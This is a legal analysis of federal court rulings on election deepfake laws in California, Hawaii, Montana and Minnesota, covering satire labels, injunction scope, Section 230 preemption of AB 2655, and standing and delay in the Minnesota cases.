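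Park first considered the scope of Act 191, which covered media made with "digital technology", a term the act did not define, and distribution "by any means". At the hearing on December 3, 2025, the state's lawyer conceded that this included private posts and direct messages, even if only one person saw them. A woman who sent her sister a convincing fake of the governor could therefore face prosecution, whether or not the sister planned to vote, if the authorities could show that she recklessly disregarded the risk to his electoral prospects. Park then compared the act's unconstitutional applications, to satire, parody and political commentary, with its constitutional applications, to defamation and fraud, and found that the first group would "consistently outweigh" the second.

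The concession about private messages is the most persuasive part of Park's reasoning, since a message to one person poses little threat to an election. The point about digital technology is less persuasive. Park accepted that the term could include any change to an image, "no matter how minor", but the act also required that a reasonable viewer believe in speech or conduct that never happened, and cropping a photograph rarely creates that belief. She also gave little weight to the act's constitutional applications. Hawaii had argued that much of what Act 191 restricted was unprotected defamation. Park used this as evidence that the state could rely on its defamation laws, but she did not estimate how much it added to those applications.

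### The satire label

California also argued that satirists could label their work and publish it. Mendez treated the label as compelled speech because it made satirists deliver a message they would not have chosen. The state asked for the more lenient test that courts apply to campaign finance disclosures, such as the names of donors. In 2024 Mendez held that the label would fail even that test, and in 2025 he held that strict scrutiny applied. The label, which he wrote "would kill the joke", interferes with the speech itself, while a notice of who paid for an ad gives voters information about the speaker.

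The label had to be as large as the largest text on screen, which made the requirement more burdensome. The satire label is eleven words long, so if a video opens with a one-word title that spans the frame, a label in the same size could fill the screen. Kohls said the label covered the entire frame of his video. For comparison, Mendez cited a Ninth Circuit decision against San Francisco, which had tried to require a health warning covering 20 percent of certain drink advertisements.

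California then offered to give up the size rule if the court would keep the rest of the exception. Mendez refused. He reasoned that the law would still single out satire and parody for labeling, while media seriously meant to deceive, which is arguably more harmful, would need no label. This is true but a little misleading, because AB 2839 banned seriously deceptive media, and the label was a condition for escaping that ban. A simpler reason to refuse is that once the ban itself is unconstitutional, satirists need no exception to it, and dropping the size rule would not fix the ban.

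Mendez also changed his mind about the spoken-label rule for audio recordings. His 2024 injunction spared the rule, which he had called reasonable "on its face". In 2025 he struck it down along with everything else, because it was in the part of the law about candidates who make deepfakes of themselves and so depended on who was speaking.

In the 2024 order, Mendez suggested that a labeling requirement could be constitutional if it was "narrowly tailored enough", and in 2025 he contrasted California's rules with a general duty to label all deceptive content. Hawaii's labeling exception was closer to a general duty because any speaker could use it, but it had a similar rule on label size and also required edited media to cite the original sources. Park held that it altered the plaintiffs' message and was also subject to strict scrutiny. A state that wants a general labeling requirement will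 need a smaller label, and probably also evidence that labels work better than the corrections other people can post.

### Montana's altered flyers

Montana's law raised the same issues for a political committee. Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, runs Accountability in State Government, which mails voters flyers about legislators' records. *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026) describes three flyers from the 2026 primaries. Two showed candidates with pride flags and pronoun pins to characterize legislation they had supported. The third showed a candidate who had voted for a higher gas tax holding a pump that spilled dollar bills, with the price listed as an "Arm" and a "Leg". Each flyer led to a complaint to the commissioner of political practices.

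Montana argued that the flyers were "visual metaphors" and clearly covered by its exemption for satire and parody, which need no label. That exemption should have made its law easier to defend than California's. Bartel's lawyers replied that the law did not define "satire" or "parody" and that the sitting legislators who had complained evidently disagreed with Montana's reading. They argued that an undefined exemption makes a law somewhat less overbroad but also more vague. They also objected to the label that Bartel would need if the exemption did not apply. A flyer accurately reporting a senator's vote on the gas tax would have to carry a label stating that it showed conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful", and readers might take this to mean that the reported vote was false.

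Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction on September 16, 2026. According to AI Challenge Watch's summary, she held that the law restricted speech based on content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored to the state's compelling interest in protecting elections. The viewpoint problem resembles California's, and MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the law as a disclaimer rule for "negative political ads". The commissioner had told the court that he would dismiss the complaints, but Watters held that this did not end the dispute.

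Bartel also claimed that the law was vague. The summary records only the free speech holding, so it is unclear whether the Montana decision supports the vagueness holdings in California and Hawaii. AI Challenge Watch lists the case as active, with no entry after the injunction.

### Whom the injunctions protect

The reasoning in these cases would protect almost any political speaker, but the orders themselves are narrower:

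| Order | Officials it restrains | Speakers it protects |
|---|---|---|
| California, October 2024 (preliminary) | Attorney general and secretary of state | Everyone the law covered, except under the audio label rule |
| California, August 2025 (permanent) | Attorney general and secretary of state | Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert |
| Hawaii, January 2026 (permanent) | Attorney general, Campaign Spending Commission members and, according to a footnote, the Honolulu prosecutor | Everyone the law covers |
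| Montana, September 2026 (preliminary) | Commissioner of political practices and attorney general | Bartel and his committee |

*Trump v. CASA* (2025) likely explains the differences. In that case, the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. Watters cited it when she limited her order to Bartel and the committee. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the ruling allowed them to run the ads they had planned for the general election. The law still applied to any other committee that wanted to run similar ads.

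Mendez issued a temporary order before *CASA* and a final order after it. The temporary order barred the state from enforcing nearly all of AB 2839 against anyone. The final order, which replaced it, protects only the three named plaintiffs, and Mendez did not explain the change. A California satirist outside the case therefore lost the temporary order's protection. The state would still have had trouble enforcing the 2024 text against that satirist, because any defendant could cite Mendez's reasoning, but a district court's decision does not bind other judges.

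Park did not discuss *CASA*, which predated her order, and she barred enforcement of Act 191 without limiting the protection to The Babylon Bee and O'Brien. If Hawaii challenged the injunction's scope, *CASA* would be the obvious basis. The breadth mattered to other speakers because the act's restrictions were due to resume on February 2, 2026, three days after the ruling.

All of these orders leave speakers open to private lawsuits. An injunction binds only the defendants and people acting with them, and no candidate or voter group was a defendant. All three laws, as the courts considered them, allowed private suits, and Hawaii's allowed them by depicted people and organizations representing voters. A speaker facing such a suit would have to raise the First Amendment as a defense, possibly before a state judge who is free to disagree with the federal rulings. Hawaii's other county prosecutors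 were not defendants either. Mendez's permanent injunction mentions only AB 2839, so it does not by its terms stop California from enforcing the 2026 rewrite, AB 502, even against Kohls.

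## Standing, delay and Section 230 in cases that left vagueness undecided

Courts have ruled on several challenges to deepfake laws without deciding whether the laws were unconstitutionally vague. A court struck down California's AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects online platforms from liability for their users' posts. In Minnesota, the early rulings depended on whether the plaintiffs had standing and how long they had waited to sue.

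### What AB 2655 required of platforms

AB 2655 covered websites, apps, search engines, advertising networks and social media services with at least a million California users in the previous 12 months. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) sets out the main duties:

- A platform had to give California residents an easy way to report suspected fakes and answer each report within 36 hours.
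- It had to remove a reported fake within 72 hours if the fake met a harm clause almost identical to AB 2839's. This duty applied from 120 days before an election through election day, and for 60 days afterwards for some content. The platform also had to find and remove copies of anything it had already taken down.
- It had to label certain other reported fakes as manipulated, including those posted too early for the removal duty. This duty began six months before an election.

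AB 2655's removal and labeling duties applied only if the platform knew that the content met the law's conditions or recklessly disregarded that fact. The law exempted satire and parody without requiring a label, but did not define either term.

AB 2655 let candidates and officials who had reported a fake sue if they disagreed with the platform's response. The attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys could sue too. A court could order the platform to comply but could not award damages. The law let nobody sue over a wrongly removed post, so the safest policy for a platform was to remove anything doubtful.

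The platforms argued that they could not make these decisions reliably for the volume of content they handle. X received about 224 million user reports worldwide in the first half of 2024, though few can have concerned California elections. Rumble, a video platform that joined the litigation, gave more direct evidence. It relies on people watching videos to moderate them, receives about 12,000 hours of new video a day, and knows of no software that can identify materially deceptive content, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026).

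Judge Mendez accepted the platforms' estimate that at least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections. By X Corp.'s breakdown, 539 of them were county and city clerks, whom AB 2655 treated as elections officials rather than candidates. Platforms would have had to keep track of the clerks anyway, so the error does little to weaken the argument about the law's burden.

### Why Section 230 overrode AB 2655

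Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, partly to encourage websites to moderate content without fear of lawsuits. Its best-known provision, subsection (c)(1), bars anyone from treating a provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Another subsection bars liability under any inconsistent state law, which Section 230 overrides, or "preempts", under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause.

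California's Senate Judiciary Committee predicted a Section 230 challenge, and the first version of the bill included a clause preserving platforms' rights under the federal statute. Legislators deleted the clause about five weeks later, as Alliance Defending Freedom points out.

Mendez ruled from the bench on August 5, 2025. The Ninth Circuit's test for subsection (c)(1) has three parts, and two were easily met: X and Rumble provide interactive computer services, and AB 2655 concerned posts by their users. That left the question of whether the law treated the platforms as publishers. According to X Corp.'s account of the ruling, Mendez held that all three duties did:

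1. Removing posts is something publishers do, and the Ninth Circuit had called it "quintessential publishing conduct" in *Calise v. Meta* (2024).
2. Adding a label is similar to editing, because it changes how a post appears.
3. The reporting duty depended on the other two, since its purpose was to identify posts for removal or labeling.

Section 230 leaves platforms free to do any of this voluntarily. For example, YouTube labels Kohls's Harris video "altered or synthetic content", according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

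Mendez also held that the reporting duty violated subsection (c)(2)(B), which protects platforms from liability for "any action taken" to give people the technical means to restrict objectionable material. He reasoned that a platform could build a reporting tool and still face a lawsuit if the state found it inadequate. This ground is weaker than the first because AB 2655 penalized a company for offering no reporting tool or a poor one, and it is a stretch to call that liability for an action the company took.

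He concluded that no part of AB 2655 could remain in force on its own. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), dated August 20, bars the attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing any part of the law against X and Rumble.

### The constitutional claims Mendez did not decide

X and Rumble had also argued that AB 2655 violated the First Amendment and was overbroad and vague. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for them under Section 230 and did not "at this time reach" those claims. Courts generally avoid constitutional questions when a statute settles the case, so the ruling does not indicate whether the vagueness claim had merit.

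The creators' claims ended differently from the platforms'. The formal judgment names only X and Rumble, although Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez had also granted summary judgment to the creators. Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert had brought constitutional claims but no Section 230 claim. AB 2655 imposed no duties on them, but they complained that it would make platforms take down their work. Rickert, for instance, wanted to repost the Harris video and share AI-generated images of Donald Trump running from the police, but held back because of the law.

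The creators settled this part of the case. California promised not to enforce AB 2655 against any provider of an interactive computer service, and both sides told Mendez that he no longer needed to decide whether the law was constitutional. He approved the agreement on August 28, 2025. It goes further than the injunction because it also covers platforms that never sued, and nearly every platform large enough to fall under AB 2655 is a provider of an interactive computer service.

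### California's appeal

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on September 19, 2025 (No. 25-6138). The state filed its opening brief on January 12, 2026, and the challengers answered on March 11. These dates come from *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the nonprofit law firm that represents Kohls. As of August 2026, the page listed no oral argument or decision.

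The appeal concerns only AB 2655. Alliance Defending Freedom treats the AB 2839 judgment as a precedent from a separate dispute, and its lawyers told the Ninth Circuit that they knew of no related case pending there. California therefore appears not to have appealed the ruling that AB 2839 was void for vagueness, in which case the Ninth Circuit will not review it.

California argues in its opening brief that Section 230 does not stop states from requiring platforms to remove certain material, according to MediaPost's *California To Court*. X Corp. quotes more of the brief while arguing against it. California concedes two parts of the *Calise* test and disputes only whether AB 2655 treats platforms as publishers, giving three reasons why it does not.

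Its main reason is that AB 2655 leaves platforms "no editorial discretion", because a platform must act on any reported fake that meets the law's conditions, whatever it thinks of the post. X replies that Section 230 forbids laws that force a platform to make a particular publishing decision. X has the better argument, because an order telling a newspaper to withdraw an article still regulates the newspaper as a publisher, even though it takes away the editor's choice. Platforms would also have to judge whether a post was authentic, harmful or satirical before they knew whether the law required them to remove it.

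California also argues that AB 2655 does not make platforms monitor their users, because its duties begin with a report. *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019) gives this argument some support, since the Ninth Circuit let a city penalize rental websites for processing bookings of unlicensed homes. But those websites could comply by refusing the bookings and leaving the listings up. A platform could comply with AB 2655's removal duty only by taking down a user's post, and the duty to find copies of removed posts looks much like monitoring.

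The state's remaining argument is that platforms would be liable for breaking a statute rather than for their publishing decisions. If accepted, this argument would let a state avoid Section 230 by writing any publishing duty into a statute. The Ninth Circuit has applied Section 230 to claims based on statutes, including in *Calise*.

The reporting duty may be easier to defend. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), the Ninth Circuit barred claims over posts that Twitter had failed to remove, but allowed a claim that its tools for reporting child sexual abuse material were defective. California could argue by analogy that a state may require a working reporting tool even if it can't require removal. This argument would save little of AB 2655, because platforms could still receive a report, reply within 36 hours and leave the fake online.

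### The vagueness argument on appeal

A party that won in the trial court can defend its victory on grounds the judge did not decide. Alliance Defending Freedom has therefore asked the Ninth Circuit to hold, as an alternative to Section 230, that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment and is overbroad and vague. X did not argue these points but joined any request by the other challengers to affirm on First Amendment grounds.

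The overbreadth argument is that AB 2655 covers a great deal of protected political speech, and that the threat of lawsuits would push platforms to remove still more. The vagueness argument is that four parts of the law are unclear. The first two, the definition of materially deceptive content and its exception for "minor modifications", also appeared in AB 2839. The third is the harm clause, which Mendez had already found too vague in AB 2839. The fourth, new to AB 2655, is the requirement that platforms use "state-of-the-art techniques" to identify fakes.

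If no available software can identify materially deceptive content, it is unclear whether "state-of-the-art" would require Rumble to develop something better or whether careful human review would be enough. A court might solve this problem by reading the phrase to mean the best tools currently available. The harm clause is harder to fix through interpretation, because a platform can't predict how a video will affect a candidate's prospects any better than a satirist can.

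California has a response to the vagueness challenge that it lacked for AB 2839. A platform that misjudged a post would face a court order to remove or label it, but no damages, fine or prison sentence, and the order would make the platform's obligation clear. This reduces the unfairness to the platform, but not the risk that a cautious platform would remove speakers' lawful posts.

If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Mendez about Section 230, it does not need to discuss vagueness. If it disagrees, it could decide the constitutional claims itself, but appeals courts usually send undecided claims back to the trial judge.

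### The parody label in Minnesota

Kohls sued Minnesota on September 27, 2024, ten days after he sued California. His co-plaintiff was Mary Franson, a state representative who had reposted the Harris video. They asked for a preliminary injunction against the state's criminal deepfake statute, which has no exception for satire.

The state supported its defense with declarations from two experts, who argued that counterspeech was not enough to deal with deepfakes. One of them, the communication researcher Jeff Hancock, cited a journal article that did not exist. Attorney General Keith Ellison admitted that ChatGPT had invented the article and asked to file a corrected declaration, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The federal district court refused and excluded the whole declaration on January 10, 2025, because the invented material called its "competence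 and credibility" into question.

The exclusion did not help the challengers, because the court denied them an injunction the same day for reasons unrelated to whether counterspeech works. It held that Kohls lacked standing because the statute did not cover his videos, which he had labeled as parody. Franson had standing because she had shared Musk's post of the Harris video, which carried no label, but the court found that she had waited too long to ask for emergency relief.

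The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, affirmed on February 9, 2026. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), which asked the full court to reconsider, quotes the central parts of the decision. Minnesota defines a deepfake as something "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it. The three-judge panel held that Kohls's videos were not deepfakes because they were "labeled as parodies", so the statute posed no threat to him and he had no injury for a court to remedy.

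The petition's main objection is that the panel applied the wrong test. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court held that people can challenge a speech law before anyone prosecutes them if the law "arguably" covers what they want to say. They don't have to prove that they would be convicted. Kohls had asked the panel to apply this test, but it decided that the statute did not in fact cover his videos.

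The objection is persuasive. Minnesota's definition concerns how realistic a recording is and does not mention labels. Kohls's label was in the YouTube title, not in the video itself, and fact-checkers had thought the video realistic enough to need a warning. The panel's argument that viewers judge a video partly by its title is reasonable, but it shows only that the statute might not apply to Kohls, and under the Supreme Court's test he needed only an arguable case that it did.

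When deciding standing, the Ninth Circuit accepts a challenger's reading of a law if the reading is arguable. The federal court in Hawaii applied that standard when it let The Babylon Bee sue. In California, Judge Mendez had found that the Harris video would violate AB 2839, which required a label on the video itself.

The panel's reading gives satirists some protection, since a parody label in the title was enough to take Kohls's videos outside the statute. But the protection is uncertain, because a federal court's interpretation of a state criminal law does not bind Minnesota courts. It is also little use to satirists who think a label spoils the joke, and it does not protect a video that someone else reposts without the label.

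### Why Franson had waited too long

Franson's delay in suing undercut her claim of irreparable harm, because a long delay suggests that the plaintiff does not face an emergency. She had voted for the deepfake law in 2023 and did not sue until September 2024. The panel held that she had not given "a sufficient explanation for her sixteen-month delay".

The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute replied that under Eighth Circuit precedents, including *Ng v. Board of Regents* (2023), delay matters only if the harm has already happened and the court can't restore the earlier situation. It argued that an injunction against an ongoing restriction on speech would still prevent future harm. The petition also cited the Supreme Court's rule that losing First Amendment freedoms "for even minimal periods of time" is irreparable injury.

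Measuring Franson's delay from 2023 was harsh for part of her case. The penalty that strips convicted candidates of their nomination or office dates from 2024, and she had particular reason to fear it as an elected politician. The Harris video was also only nine weeks old when she sued. Still, the basic ban had been in force for more than a year, and she had known about it from the start.

The ruling left her constitutional claims undecided. When the district court denied the injunction, it wrote that it would "eventually" decide them. The Eighth Circuit denied the March 9, 2026 petition for rehearing. As of August 2026, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reported that the case was on hold for possible coordination with X Corp.'s suit against the same statute.

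### X Corp. v. Ellison

X brought its Minnesota case in 2025. The district court stayed X's constitutional claims and considered its Section 230 claim first. On December 2, 2025, the court held that X lacked standing to bring that claim. X had won on Section 230 in California less than four months earlier. In a footnote that Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute quotes, the Minnesota court wrote that it was "not entirely clear" whether plaintiffs in the Eighth Circuit must show that a law actually covers their conduct or only that it arguably does.

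The two states' laws make very different demands on a platform:

| | California's AB 2655 | Minnesota's deepfake statute |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Platforms with at least a million California users | Anyone who disseminates a deepfake |
| **Reports from users** | Platform must accept them and reply within 36 hours | No duty |
| **Removal and labeling** | Within 72 hours of a report | No express duty |
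| **Mental state** | Knowledge or reckless disregard that the content meets the law's conditions | Knowledge or reckless disregard that the item is a deepfake, and intent to injure a candidate or influence an election |
| **Main consequence** | Court order to comply | Jail and fines |

In California, nobody disputed that AB 2655 applied to X. The law imposed duties on large platforms, and X would have had to change its moderation system to meet them. Minnesota's statute has no such duties. X could be guilty under it only if hosting a user's post counted as disseminating it and X itself had the required knowledge and intent. That intent is much harder to show for a company hosting millions of posts than for a person who chooses to share one.

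The standing ruling leaves open whether Section 230 would protect X if Minnesota prosecuted it over a user's post. X would have a strong defense, because Section 230's exception for criminal law covers only federal crimes. Kohls could not use the same defense for his own videos, since Section 230 protects only against liability for content that someone else provided.
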